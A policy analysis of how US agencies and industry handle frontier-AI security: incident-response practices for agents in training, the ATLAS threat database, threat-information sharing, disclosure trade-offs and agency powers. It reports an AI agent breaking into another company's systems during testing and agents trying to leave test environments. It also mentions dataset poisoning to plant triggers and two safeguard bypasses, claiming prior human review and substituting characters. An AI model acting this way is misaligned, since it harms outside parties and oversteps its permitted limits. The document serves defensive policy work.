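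SP 800-218A gives the clearest answer on who should do the work. It distinguishes organisations that produce models, those that build systems on them, and those that buy the systems. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers agree with producers on which party will do each task and how that party will show the task is done. A frontier developer could make a similar agreement with a cloud company or an outside evaluator. Without one, each party might assume that another was monitoring the logs.

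### Harm before release

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. Because the harm occurred during a test, OpenAI would have had no duties to Hugging Face at the time under a lifecycle model in which duties to outsiders begin at deployment.

In the OECD lifecycle model, the incident falls under the "verify and validate" stage, where the developer checks and interprets the AI model's output. The duty to keep assessing the system's effects on the world begins two stages later. A developer could therefore do everything the OECD lists for testing without anyone monitoring whether the test was affecting other companies.

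Ee and colleagues came closer. They wanted outside experts to review safety plans before training, and developers to alert others if testing revealed serious dangers that the developer couldn't reduce. But they described evaluation as a way of provoking harmful behaviour "in a safe environment". It was reasonable to assume the environment was safe in 2023, when models could do little on their own, but that assumption failed in July. OpenAI's 2022 account of its own lifecycle, which Ee and colleagues summarise, likewise put detecting and responding to misuse in the deployment stage.

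SP 800-218A gets the timing right, since the monitoring it recommends applies during evaluation and should raise an alert when a model's activity passes a risk threshold. A developer that followed this advice might have noticed the agents' behaviour. The document's weakness is that it was written to keep threats out of the development environment. Its examples of threats include poisoned data, stolen weights and supply chain attacks, but not a model that breaks into someone else's computers. Its response tasks cover vulnerabilities in the developer's software, so a developer could complete them without telling the victim.

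The definition of deployment also causes a problem. Suppose a developer starts training an agent in January, first tests it with access to tools in March, lets its own engineers use it from May, and releases it in July. If monitoring is required only from deployment, and the developer takes deployment to mean public release, the agent can act for four months before the requirement applies. Counting internal use as deployment shortens the gap to two months, but the requirement still doesn't cover the tests.

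An AI agent could be more dangerous during testing than after release. Testers may have good reason to switch safeguards off, because safeguards hide what a model can do. The October practices are aimed particularly at pre-deployment agents "with reduced safeguards", according to a CISA statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### The October 2026 practices

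In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), CAISSI, SISC and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

The practices cover five stages of handling an incident, with two each for preparing, detecting and responding, one for recovering and three for reporting. A developer could go through all five stages in one week of a training run, so the practices fit inside the training and evaluation stages of a lifecycle model and don't replace the model.

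A few of them do tie a duty to a point in development. Developers should carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but a developer could rely on an assessment made before the agent became much more capable.

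The agencies also ask that recovery procedures for incidents during training avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused the incident or making it harder to detect if it recurs. This risk is specific to training, because the model is still learning from what happens to it. Developers should also keep the weights and intermediate checkpoints that investigators need, since the model changes as training continues and later versions may behave differently.

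The source of an agent incident is an AI system, whereas the target of a cybersecurity incident can be any system or information. The July break-in was plausibly both: a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and an agent incident for OpenAI. The agencies expect such overlap, but their definition of an agent incident also covers events with no victim outside the company and events outside computing, such as an agent moving machinery without authorisation. The definition covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit limits, so a breach still counts even if the developer never told the agent to leave other companies alone. But two companies may disagree about what their implicit limits were.

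The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an agent incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This includes an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. The developer would learn much the same from the failed attempt as from a successful one, with far less harm to anyone else.

The reporting stage names four audiences:

- Affected parties: everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target.
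- CISA and law enforcement, wherever the law already requires a report.
- CAISSI and SISC: voluntary reports of agent incidents and near-misses, which follow any mandatory ones.
- The public, where appropriate and as early as feasible.

The agencies want the voluntary reports to cover which systems the agent compromised, what unsanctioned actions it took, and why it took them. An ordinary breach report might record that someone used a stolen password, but CAISSI would also want to know why an agent with a different task looked for one. Probably only developers can answer that, and the practices do not require them to.

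### The revision of SP 800-61

The October practices build on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. NIST finished the current revision only in April 2025, aligning it with the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025), and now plans to revise the guide again for AI.

The plan comes from IR 8621, NIST's report on its workshop of 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote in his abstract for NIST that every phase of the traditional response cycle, from preparation to the review afterwards, needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. The final report similarly warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk.

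The participants thought so because an agent failure may unfold faster than people can react, and because investigators may be unable to reproduce it, since the same model can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov adds that a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company may hold the records, and that participants wanted contracts to settle notification, audit rights and access to evidence in advance. Booth and colleagues had suggested agreements for assigning security tasks, and the same contracts could cover those tasks too.

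NIST is considering two parts for the revised guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The split goes back to the workshop, where slides by Raunak and Cihon proposed separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for harm from its misuse or malfunction. A company attacked by an agent could use the existing guidance or perhaps Part A, but the company running the agent would need Part B, which NIST has not committed to. The October practices meet that need during training and evaluation, but a developer whose agent misbehaves while a customer is using it would have less guidance.

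NIST also plans to examine how its guidance on logs should cover events across a model's life. Logs of these events would help an investigator trace an agent's conduct to a particular version of the model and to the training that produced it. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines for any of this work. Given the delays to the overlays, developers probably shouldn't wait for it.

### Who should own the lifecycle model

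Ee and colleagues assigned the lifecycle model to the FMF, NIST or both. The case for the FMF is that only developers can say in what order the steps of development happen. The OECD model has one box for training, but a frontier developer may train a model, give it tools, let it practise tasks, test it, and return it to training several times. An outsider would struggle to identify when the model can first affect anyone outside the company. Developers' accounts may also differ, which is a reason for a forum to reconcile them.

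The same companies would benefit from placing the boundaries between stages late in the lifecycle. If "deployment" means public release, duties tied to it don't apply to internal use or testing. A developer might choose that definition in good faith, since public release is the obvious milestone for a business, but it would still exclude the period when the July incident occurred.

NIST's advantage is that it can connect each stage to safeguards that organisations already know. In the October document, nine of the ten items under the first practice cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or its incident guide. The tenth item is for developers to give agents instructions that clearly state the task and its limits, which conventional software did not require. Most of the citations are to broad outcomes, so NIST would still have to connect them to the specific controls in SP 800-53. NIST is probably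 best placed to do this because it maintains both the framework and SP 800-53.

Joint authorship is the arrangement the government has tried. SP 800-218A had an author from CISA, and NIST published it six months after a workshop at which AI developers and others made suggestions. Three agencies produced the October practices, which appeared about three months after the Hugging Face incident, quickly by the standards of NIST's overlays. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices also drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, so the government has some first-hand knowledge of the evaluation stage.

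Government agencies wrote the October practices. Members of the NIST consortium's task group on agents gave feedback, and the agencies decided how to use it. This is some evidence that agencies can write practices together quickly when an incident makes them urgent. It is weaker evidence that NIST and the FMF could jointly write a full lifecycle model, because they would have to agree on the internal stages of competing companies and on duties that take up those companies' time.

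It would be sensible for the FMF to describe the sequence of work and for NIST to decide when each duty starts, after publishing a draft for comment. NIST could avoid arguments about stage names by tying each duty to an event. Monitoring might start with the first run in which an agent can execute commands, and protection of the weights might start with the first saved checkpoint of a model above a certain size. SP 800-218A already does this on a small scale when it tells developers to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new data sources. An assessor could find the date of each event in the developer's logs, and the duty would apply whether the company called the work training, evaluation or internal use.

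## Threat databases and the sharing of threat information

A threat database is a maintained record of the methods attackers use or could use, with matching defences. It helps a developer judge which controls are worth having and when each must be in place. For example, a cap on outbound traffic is only worth having if someone might try to copy the weights over a network. Databases grow slowly, so companies and agencies also need ways to warn each other quickly about new attacks. In both cases, they have to consider what attackers could learn from the same information.

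### How MITRE builds ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older database of ordinary cyberattacks. Security teams use ATT&CK mainly to look for gaps in their defences. They list the methods used by an attacker they fear and check whether they would notice or block each one. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 medium and large enterprises, in which 81% used ATT&CK but only 57% found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools. Many struggled to match its techniques to the products they had bought or the events in their logs.

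ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an aim the attacker has at some point in an attack, such as getting into a system or staying there.
- A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.
- A case study describes how a real attacker, or researchers imitating one, combined several techniques.
- A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques.

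Suppose an attacker works out which public dataset a developer uses and alters some of its records, giving the finished model a hidden trigger. A case study would set out the steps and link each one to a technique. Another developer could then look up the mitigations for those techniques and check whether it had adopted them. The links are more useful than the details of the attack because the next attacker will probably choose a different dataset.

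MITRE includes attack techniques in its database even if no real attacker has used them. It gives each technique a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system, for instance in an authorised test attack, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it.

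These grades help with setting priorities, but they reflect only what has become public. MITRE's data for July 2026 lists studying a target's papers in journals and conference proceedings as only "feasible". Spies surely read journals, but reading leaves no trace for the victim to report. A frontier developer worried about foreign intelligence services can expect the same bias elsewhere in ATLAS, because those services work hardest to hide what they do.

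MITRE's staff maintain the ATLAS database and accept outside proposals. Much of its recent growth came from Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the phase that ended in April added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases and started a rapid-response report for major incidents. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributing organisations, most of them banks, security companies and other businesses that use AI. Microsoft is the only FMF member among them. Other developers may contribute by other routes, but the list suggests that ATLAS, like NIST's overlays, has so far drawn more on organisations that use AI than on those that build frontier models.

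In September 2025, ATLAS held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. By August 2026, EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, counted 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The figure of 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since MITRE's data for May 2026 lists 101 techniques. ATT&CK remains much larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers ordinary company networks.

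Coverage of AI agents has grown quickly, partly because agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, which makes them useful to an intruder already inside a network. MITRE added a group of agent techniques in autumn 2025 with Zenity, a security company, and now labels the techniques that apply to agents so that users can find them. In February, MITRE (2026) also mapped ways of attacking OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS. The team looked for chokepoints, the techniques that several attacks rely on, because blocking one of these gives a defender more protection for the same work.

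NIST maintains a separate classification of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST released on 9 November, sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy gives writers of other standards a common vocabulary, whereas ATLAS collects evidence about particular techniques. NIST's overlays start from the taxonomy, so a developer that tracks attacks in ATLAS will have to translate between the two to find the corresponding controls. Ee and colleagues recommended mapping attack techniques to defences, as others had already done between ATT&CK and SP 800-53. For frontier AI, such a mapping would probably be more useful than cataloguing another 50 techniques.

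### Attacks on models and attacks that use models

Ee and colleagues distinguished attacks on a model, such as planting a trigger in it, from uses of a model against someone else, such as asking it to write malware. They called these "effect on model" and "effect on world", and wanted a record of each because the two records serve different people. A developer can use the first to protect its own systems. Even a hospital or water company that uses no AI could use the second to prepare for attacks by people with access to a capable model. Developers also need the second record to decide which abilities to test for before release.

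MITRE has done about half of what Ee and colleagues wanted for attacks on models, expanding ATLAS but not reorganising it. They thought that tactics borrowed from cybersecurity described AI systems poorly, and suggested new ones such as compromising the training pipeline and bypassing guardrails. Neither is among the 16 tactics in MITRE's July data. MITRE has added four tactics since their paper appeared, and all four have counterparts in ATT&CK, as do 14 of the 16 overall. This overlap makes ATLAS easier for security teams to learn, though probably not for the researchers who train models.

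Nobody appears to have built the second record as a single resource, but parts of it exist. MITRE's ATT&CK includes some of the material on cyberattacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October release, which added techniques that AI enables and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. Ee and colleagues also wanted the record to cover propaganda and weapons research, which are outside ATT&CK's scope.

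The companies that run the models hold much of the best evidence. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behaviour to ATT&CK. No outside body could have done this without Anthropic's data. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had entered. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch and cases with too little detail, and the risk ratings are the company's own, so the rise may partly reflect better detection.

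Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. The least skilled attackers in its analysis used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good measure of skill. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports on an alert of 30 November, which CISA wrote with Canada's Cyber Centre, about attackers who use AI agents to automate intrusions. CISA found that these tools don't change the techniques or vulnerabilities involved, but increase the speed of attacks, the number of victims and the number of routes the attackers try.

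These findings are compatible. Companies can still use a list of techniques to learn what to defend against, but the list doesn't show that steps that used to take an intruder days may now take minutes. An entry could record how long an attack took and how much of it ran without human direction. Companies could then judge whether a control that waits for a person to review an alert is still fast enough.

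Agent incidents are harder to fit into ATLAS, because they have no attacker and MITRE describes every tactic by what "the adversary" is doing. Ee and colleagues treated autonomous systems as a possible kind of malicious actor, and MITRE could likewise enter the agent itself as the adversary. Much of the vocabulary would fit, since an agent that breaks into another company has to explore networks and obtain permissions much as a human intruder does. The mitigations would need more work, because a developer has options with its own agent that it lacks with a human intruder, such as changing how the agent is trained.

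### The missing review of critical functions

Ee and colleagues wanted CISA to apply both records to the ten most vulnerable National Critical Functions. CISA would ask which functions could fail because the AI systems they relied on failed or were attacked, and which were most exposed to attackers who used AI. They borrowed the idea from a RAND study of how climate change might affect 27 of the functions. Because AI changes much faster than the climate, they suggested looking only five to ten years ahead and repeating the exercise every one or two years.

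It is unclear whether CISA carried out such a review. The closest published work resulted from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess AI risks every year. The Department of Homeland Security used the first assessments in guidelines published in April 2024. The guidelines covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design, so they included both categories that Ee and colleagues wanted.

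But the assessments covered each sector separately and did not rank functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2024 that none of the assessments measured both how severe a harm would be and how likely it was. A ranking of the ten most vulnerable functions would need both. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the requirement to repeat the assessments.

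### Channels for fresh information

ATLAS now updates monthly, which is fast for a database, but a developer under attack needs information sooner. In March 2025 the FMF's members signed an agreement to share information with each other. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres that banks and electricity companies already use to exchange warnings. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

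| | FMF agreement | Proposed AI information-sharing centre | Clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The FMF's member companies | Not specified; intended to serve critical infrastructure sectors | Treasury in the lead, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director; AI companies and infrastructure operators can join |
| What they share | Weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats, and dangerous capabilities | Information on threats to AI security | Software vulnerabilities and patches |
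| Legal protection | The contract between members, plus any federal law that applies | Any federal law that applies | None in the order itself |
| Status | Signed March 2025 | Opening unconfirmed | Due by 2 July 2026; launch unconfirmed |

Each channel has a different purpose. FMF members can warn each other about new methods that get past their models' safeguards, but such warnings are of little use to a water company. The proposed centre would pass information to companies like that one. Under the White House order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that companies don't search for the same flaws, confirm the findings, and decide which patches should go out first. Patches have to be prioritized because a capable model might find thousands of flaws in a week, while the people who maintain the software might be able to fix only twenty.

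Companies' lawyers worry that if they share threat information, a customer might sue over the disclosure or a competitor might allege collusion, which is an antitrust risk for any industry forum. The main US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" under its rules, gives them an antitrust exemption for that sharing, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

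Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it after that date needs to check whether Congress has renewed it. Repeated short extensions are a problem because a company is unlikely to build a permanent system for sharing data when the law's protection may disappear within months.

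The law also fits frontier AI imperfectly. Congress wrote it for attacks on networks, and its definition of a threat excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. A user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal arguably falls under that exclusion. A developer's discovery that its new model could help someone make a pathogen is probably not a cyber threat indicator. The FMF agreement covers both kinds of information, so the most distinctive information its members share may have the least statutory protection. An executive order can't add that protection, since only Congress can limit people's right to sue under federal law.

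### The CVE funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so a supplier's patch, a scanner's alert and an agency's warning can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would run out the next day.

Within hours, CISA extended the contract for eleven months. The danger had been that nobody would issue new numbers, or that several bodies would issue competing ones and a company would have to work out whether three warnings described three flaws or one. The existing records were at little risk because many organisations held copies. Some board members announced a non-profit foundation to give the programme a more independent base. The following month, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database,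 as EU law already required.

ATLAS is somewhat better protected because its data is public, so another organisation could continue it from a copy, and because companies already contribute research to it through Secure AI. For ATT&CK, MITRE (2026) formed an independent advisory council in February to support the programme's long-term sustainability. A council can help spot problems early, but it can't replace the funding lost when a contract is cancelled.

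A restricted database would be more exposed than either, because outsiders would have no copy to continue from. It would also depend on trust between its members, which nobody could copy. Its operator should therefore have more than one source of funding and a written plan for handing over the records. The clearinghouse shares CVE's weakness, because the order makes it dependent on funding from Congress.

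### What an entry teaches attackers

Ee and colleagues urged the owners of both records to consider limiting public access. They feared that weaknesses in frontier models would be easy to exploit and hard to fix, so a public entry might help attackers more than defenders. They pointed to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the supplier first and the public later.

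The value of delaying publication depends on how many defenders are told early and whether attackers find the flaw anyway. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 companies, and each needs 30 days to fix it after learning about it. If the finder publishes immediately, every company is exposed for 30 days. If the finder tells 600 of them privately and publishes 30 days later, those 600 will already have fixed the flaw and the other 400 will be exposed for 30 days, so the average exposure across all 1,000 companies is 12 days.

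If attackers discover the flaw themselves on day 10, the 600 warned companies are exposed for 20 days and the other 400 for 50. The average is 32 days, slightly worse than publishing at once. On these numbers, the private warning is still better unless the chance of that discovery is above 90%. But if the warning reaches only 200 companies, the threshold falls to 30%.

AI makes attackers more likely to discover a weakness early, because one capable model may find what another has found. A private warning therefore needs to reach a large share of the affected companies or be made public quickly. The calculation also assumes that a fix exists and takes a month. But many weaknesses in models have no complete fix, and replacing an insecure technology across an economy can take years.

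In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA confirmed that US AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The problem may well take years to resolve. According to The Paypers, the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. They called for faster upgrades but did not name the affected systems or give any timetable or technical requirements.

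Naming the systems would have shown attackers where to look before most organisations could respond. Attackers still learned from the statement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. A bank had a reason to hurry but couldn't tell which of its systems to replace first. The agencies present the statement as part of a wider move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. A bank can't infer from this that the same upgrade would remove the weaknesses the developers found.

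The agencies also expect criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities, so withholding details will protect the affected systems only for a limited time. The statement seems defensible as a first notice if operators of critical systems privately receive the details they need. The administration says it is making sure infrastructure providers have the necessary information. If those details never reach the smaller operators, those operators will be in the same position as the 400 companies in the example.

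### Who should hold which information

A database can have open, restricted or classified access, and each suits different information.

| Access | Suitable information | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Categories of attack, defences, maturity grades, case studies of fixed weaknesses | Attackers read it; victims who fear publicity may not contribute |
| Restricted to approved members | Working details of weaknesses that remain open, signs of current attacks, detailed agent incident reports | Non-members stay exposed; more members mean more chances of a leak |
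| Classified | Which state is behind an attack, its plans, how an agency found out | Few engineers can read it; outsiders can't check it |

Most ATLAS entries should be public, since they describe categories of attack and many draw on research that is already public. Open access also lets universities and small companies correct mistakes. CISA's November alert shows that a public warning doesn't need to reveal much. The agency published defensive advice without incident details or the technical traces that would identify the attackers. That was probably enough for a company deciding what to fix, but a team that suspected an intrusion would have wanted the traces.

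Classified threat information is especially hard for AI developers to use. Many of their engineers are foreign nationals who can't easily get a US security clearance, and it is hard to turn a warning into a control that hundreds of employees must follow when only a few of them may read it. An agency can reduce the problem by separating the advice from its source. For example, it could tell a developer to inspect a certain kind of equipment without revealing how it learned that the equipment was unsafe.

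The same separation works within a single entry. For the poisoned dataset, the category of attack and its mitigations could be public. Other developers could see which dataset the attacker altered and how to detect the change, while the name of the intelligence service responsible stayed classified. Deciding access for each part of an entry takes more work than restricting the whole entry, but it gives defenders far more information to use.

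MITRE is the best custodian for the open tier. It already runs ATLAS, has a working process for contributions, and does not compete with any of the developers. Its main weakness is the funding risk seen with CVE, which a second funder would reduce. SISC suits the classified tier because the NSA collects the foreign intelligence and has the secure systems to hold it.

The restricted tier needs more than one custodian. The FMF is well placed to hold details of attacks on frontier models, since its members have an agreement and can act on the information. Most of the companies affected by flaws in other people's software don't belong to the FMF, so details of those flaws should go to the clearinghouse, if it is working, or to CISA. CAISSI should hold the detailed reports of agent incidents. The October practices already direct such reports to it and SISC, and developers may be more candid with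 an agency than with their competitors.

MITRE can publish only what these custodians share, and each has reasons to withhold information. FMF members might not want to reveal weaknesses in their products, and agencies tend to find secrecy safer than disclosure. Every restricted entry could therefore have a release date, perhaps 90 days after the first report, when MITRE would add the entry's category and mitigations to ATLAS. A custodian that wanted more time would have to give CAISI a reason and a new date.

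## What government agencies are empowered to do

Four powers bear on security standards: receiving secrets, writing guidance, testing models and compelling companies. They are easy to confuse because the same few agencies appear in connection with all of them, but an agency can have one power without another. For example, it can hold a detailed report of an attack on a developer and have no power to make the developer respond.

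NIST can publish a rule that two people must approve any export of model weights. CAISI could test whether the rule can be bypassed, if the developer agreed. The NSA might know that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the approvers. But none of the three could fine the developer for dropping the rule.

### Which agency holds which power

| Body | Write guidance | Test models | Receive secrets | Compel developers |
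|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | Yes | Yes, by agreement | Trade secrets, by agreement; classified work with other agencies | No |
| NSA and SISC | Yes | Yes, if the developer submits a model | Foreign intelligence; trade secrets, by agreement | Only as suppliers to national security systems |
| CISA | Yes | Supporting role | Incident and vulnerability reports | Only through reporting rules for critical infrastructure |
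| Department of Energy laboratories | Technical advice | Yes, by agreement | Nuclear weapons data | No, but federal law restricts nuclear data |

NIST's power to write guidance comes from Congress. Its founding statute covers standards and measurement, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act directed it to produce the AI Risk Management Framework. Under a separate law on federal information security, the Secretary of Commerce can make NIST's standards compulsory for federal agencies' own systems. None of these laws authorizes NIST to give orders to private developers.

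CAISI has a weaker legal basis. Its mandate comes from a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and NIST has kept the release's list of tasks almost unchanged. In May 2026, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* noted that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. A later secretary could presumably redirect it as easily as Lutnick did.

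The NSA's authority over computer security rests largely on presidential directives. A 1990 directive made its director the national manager for national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. A 2022 memorandum let the agency issue binding directives to the departments that run these systems. A developer that sells a model for a classified network has to meet the requirements for that network, but those requirements don't cover the developer's own training cluster.

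President Trump gave the NSA a further task in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs the NSA, the defence and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. This is a fairly direct mandate to help developers protect their weights. NIST is not among those named.

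CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies under a 2014 law. These directives don't bind suppliers but can still hurt them, as in 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security used one to make agencies remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Whether those rules cover a frontier developer depends on how CISA defines such operators. Even if they do, an incident involving an AI agent might not have to be reported if it stayed inside the company.

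The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, which few other evaluators know enough to do. Under the Atomic Energy Act, weapon design information is secret no matter who produces it, and the government can ask a court to stop its release. How that applies to a model's output is unsettled. ExecutiveGov reports that in August NIST signed a memorandum with the department's Office of Science on AI work. That office oversees civilian science, so the memorandum doesn't by itself give NIST access to weapons expertise.

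The strongest recent use of compulsion was through export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced the company to remove the models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls.

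### Cooperation without the power to punish

Engineers have good reason to be frank with CAISI's testers, who can't fine their employer. If the testers find a way past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it, but the same finding might lead a regulator to open an investigation. Frankness matters because a test works much better when the developer switches off safeguards, explains how they work and points out the weaknesses it already suspects. A regulator can demand documents, but it would struggle to demand that sort of help.

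NIST can work only with companies that volunteer. It can't require a company to hand over traffic logs, delay a release or fix a flaw. The least careful developers are the most likely to stay away, and those that take part can choose what to show. The Congressional Research Service identifies similar gaps in Executive Order 14409, under which major developers might decline to take part or the review might be too short to find the risks.

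It is harder to show that companies cooperate because NIST lacks power. According to SecureWorld, the latest testing agreements became public one day after the New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory review. The companies must have been negotiating before then, so the report can't have prompted the deals, but they may well have known that the idea was circulating. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, President Biden's 2023 executive order already placed some duties on AI companies. Both sets of agreements were therefore made while the government was imposing or considering mandatory requirements, and NIST's voluntary approach may work best when another part of government could be stricter.

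Companies also have commercial motives for taking part in the tests. SecureWorld argues that participants help define what the government will regard as safe AI, and quotes a security executive who thinks such testing also increases demand for security products. The tests can still be useful, but these motives suggest that companies could cooperate less if it stopped being good for business.

Export controls could damage the arrangement too. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the centre to collaborate regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security. A developer that thought its test results might be used in an export decision would have the same reason to hold back as it would with a regulator.

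### CAISSI's testing agreements

The 2024 agreements let NIST see major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan.

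The agreements give the government access it couldn't otherwise demand. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes somewhat beyond CAISI's formal mandate to lead unclassified evaluations. This testing presumably depends on other agencies for classified information and secure facilities.

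Developers get a single point of contact and an outside team looking for faults. In earlier work with Anthropic, the centre found that a user could get past safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld. A developer might have found these faults itself, but testers who also examine other companies' models are more likely to recognise a fault that several models share.

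NIST describes the aim of testing as supporting voluntary product improvements, so after a test the developer decides whether to fix a fault or postpone a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has published how many evaluations it has completed, but that count doesn't show how many changed a release. Coverage is also incomplete. SecureWorld says every major US frontier lab participates, but the five companies it names do not include Meta, which the Center for American Progress lists among American developers of frontier models.

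The announced testing concerns models, which is a larger limit for security standards. NIST does not mention inspecting a developer's access lists, employees or data centres, so a company could cooperate fully without showing anyone how it protects its weights.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead. They had 60 days from 2 June to design a process for frontier models, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who was to act through NIST's director.

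The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST's director is not on this second list, so NIST has a say in designing the process but no guaranteed say in where the threshold falls.

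The White House text is slightly ambiguous about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Read literally, the "determination" made by the NSA's director is of the threshold itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray, like most readers, takes it to cover the designation of models too. The ambiguity would hardly matter if the benchmark produced a simple score, because whoever set the pass mark would decide nearly every case. It would matter more if officials had to weigh several kinds of evidence. It is also relevant to the objection that one agency shouldn't both set a secret threshold and apply it.

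Under the voluntary framework, a developer can then do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a dozen banks and software companies on 1 May and release it publicly on 1 June. The government would get access on 1 April at the earliest, a month before the partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also comply with the wording by handing the model over on 28 April, which would leave the government only three days to search for dangerous capabilities before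 the partners received it.

The government's access is subject to appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on the terms it had signed or on other laws. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

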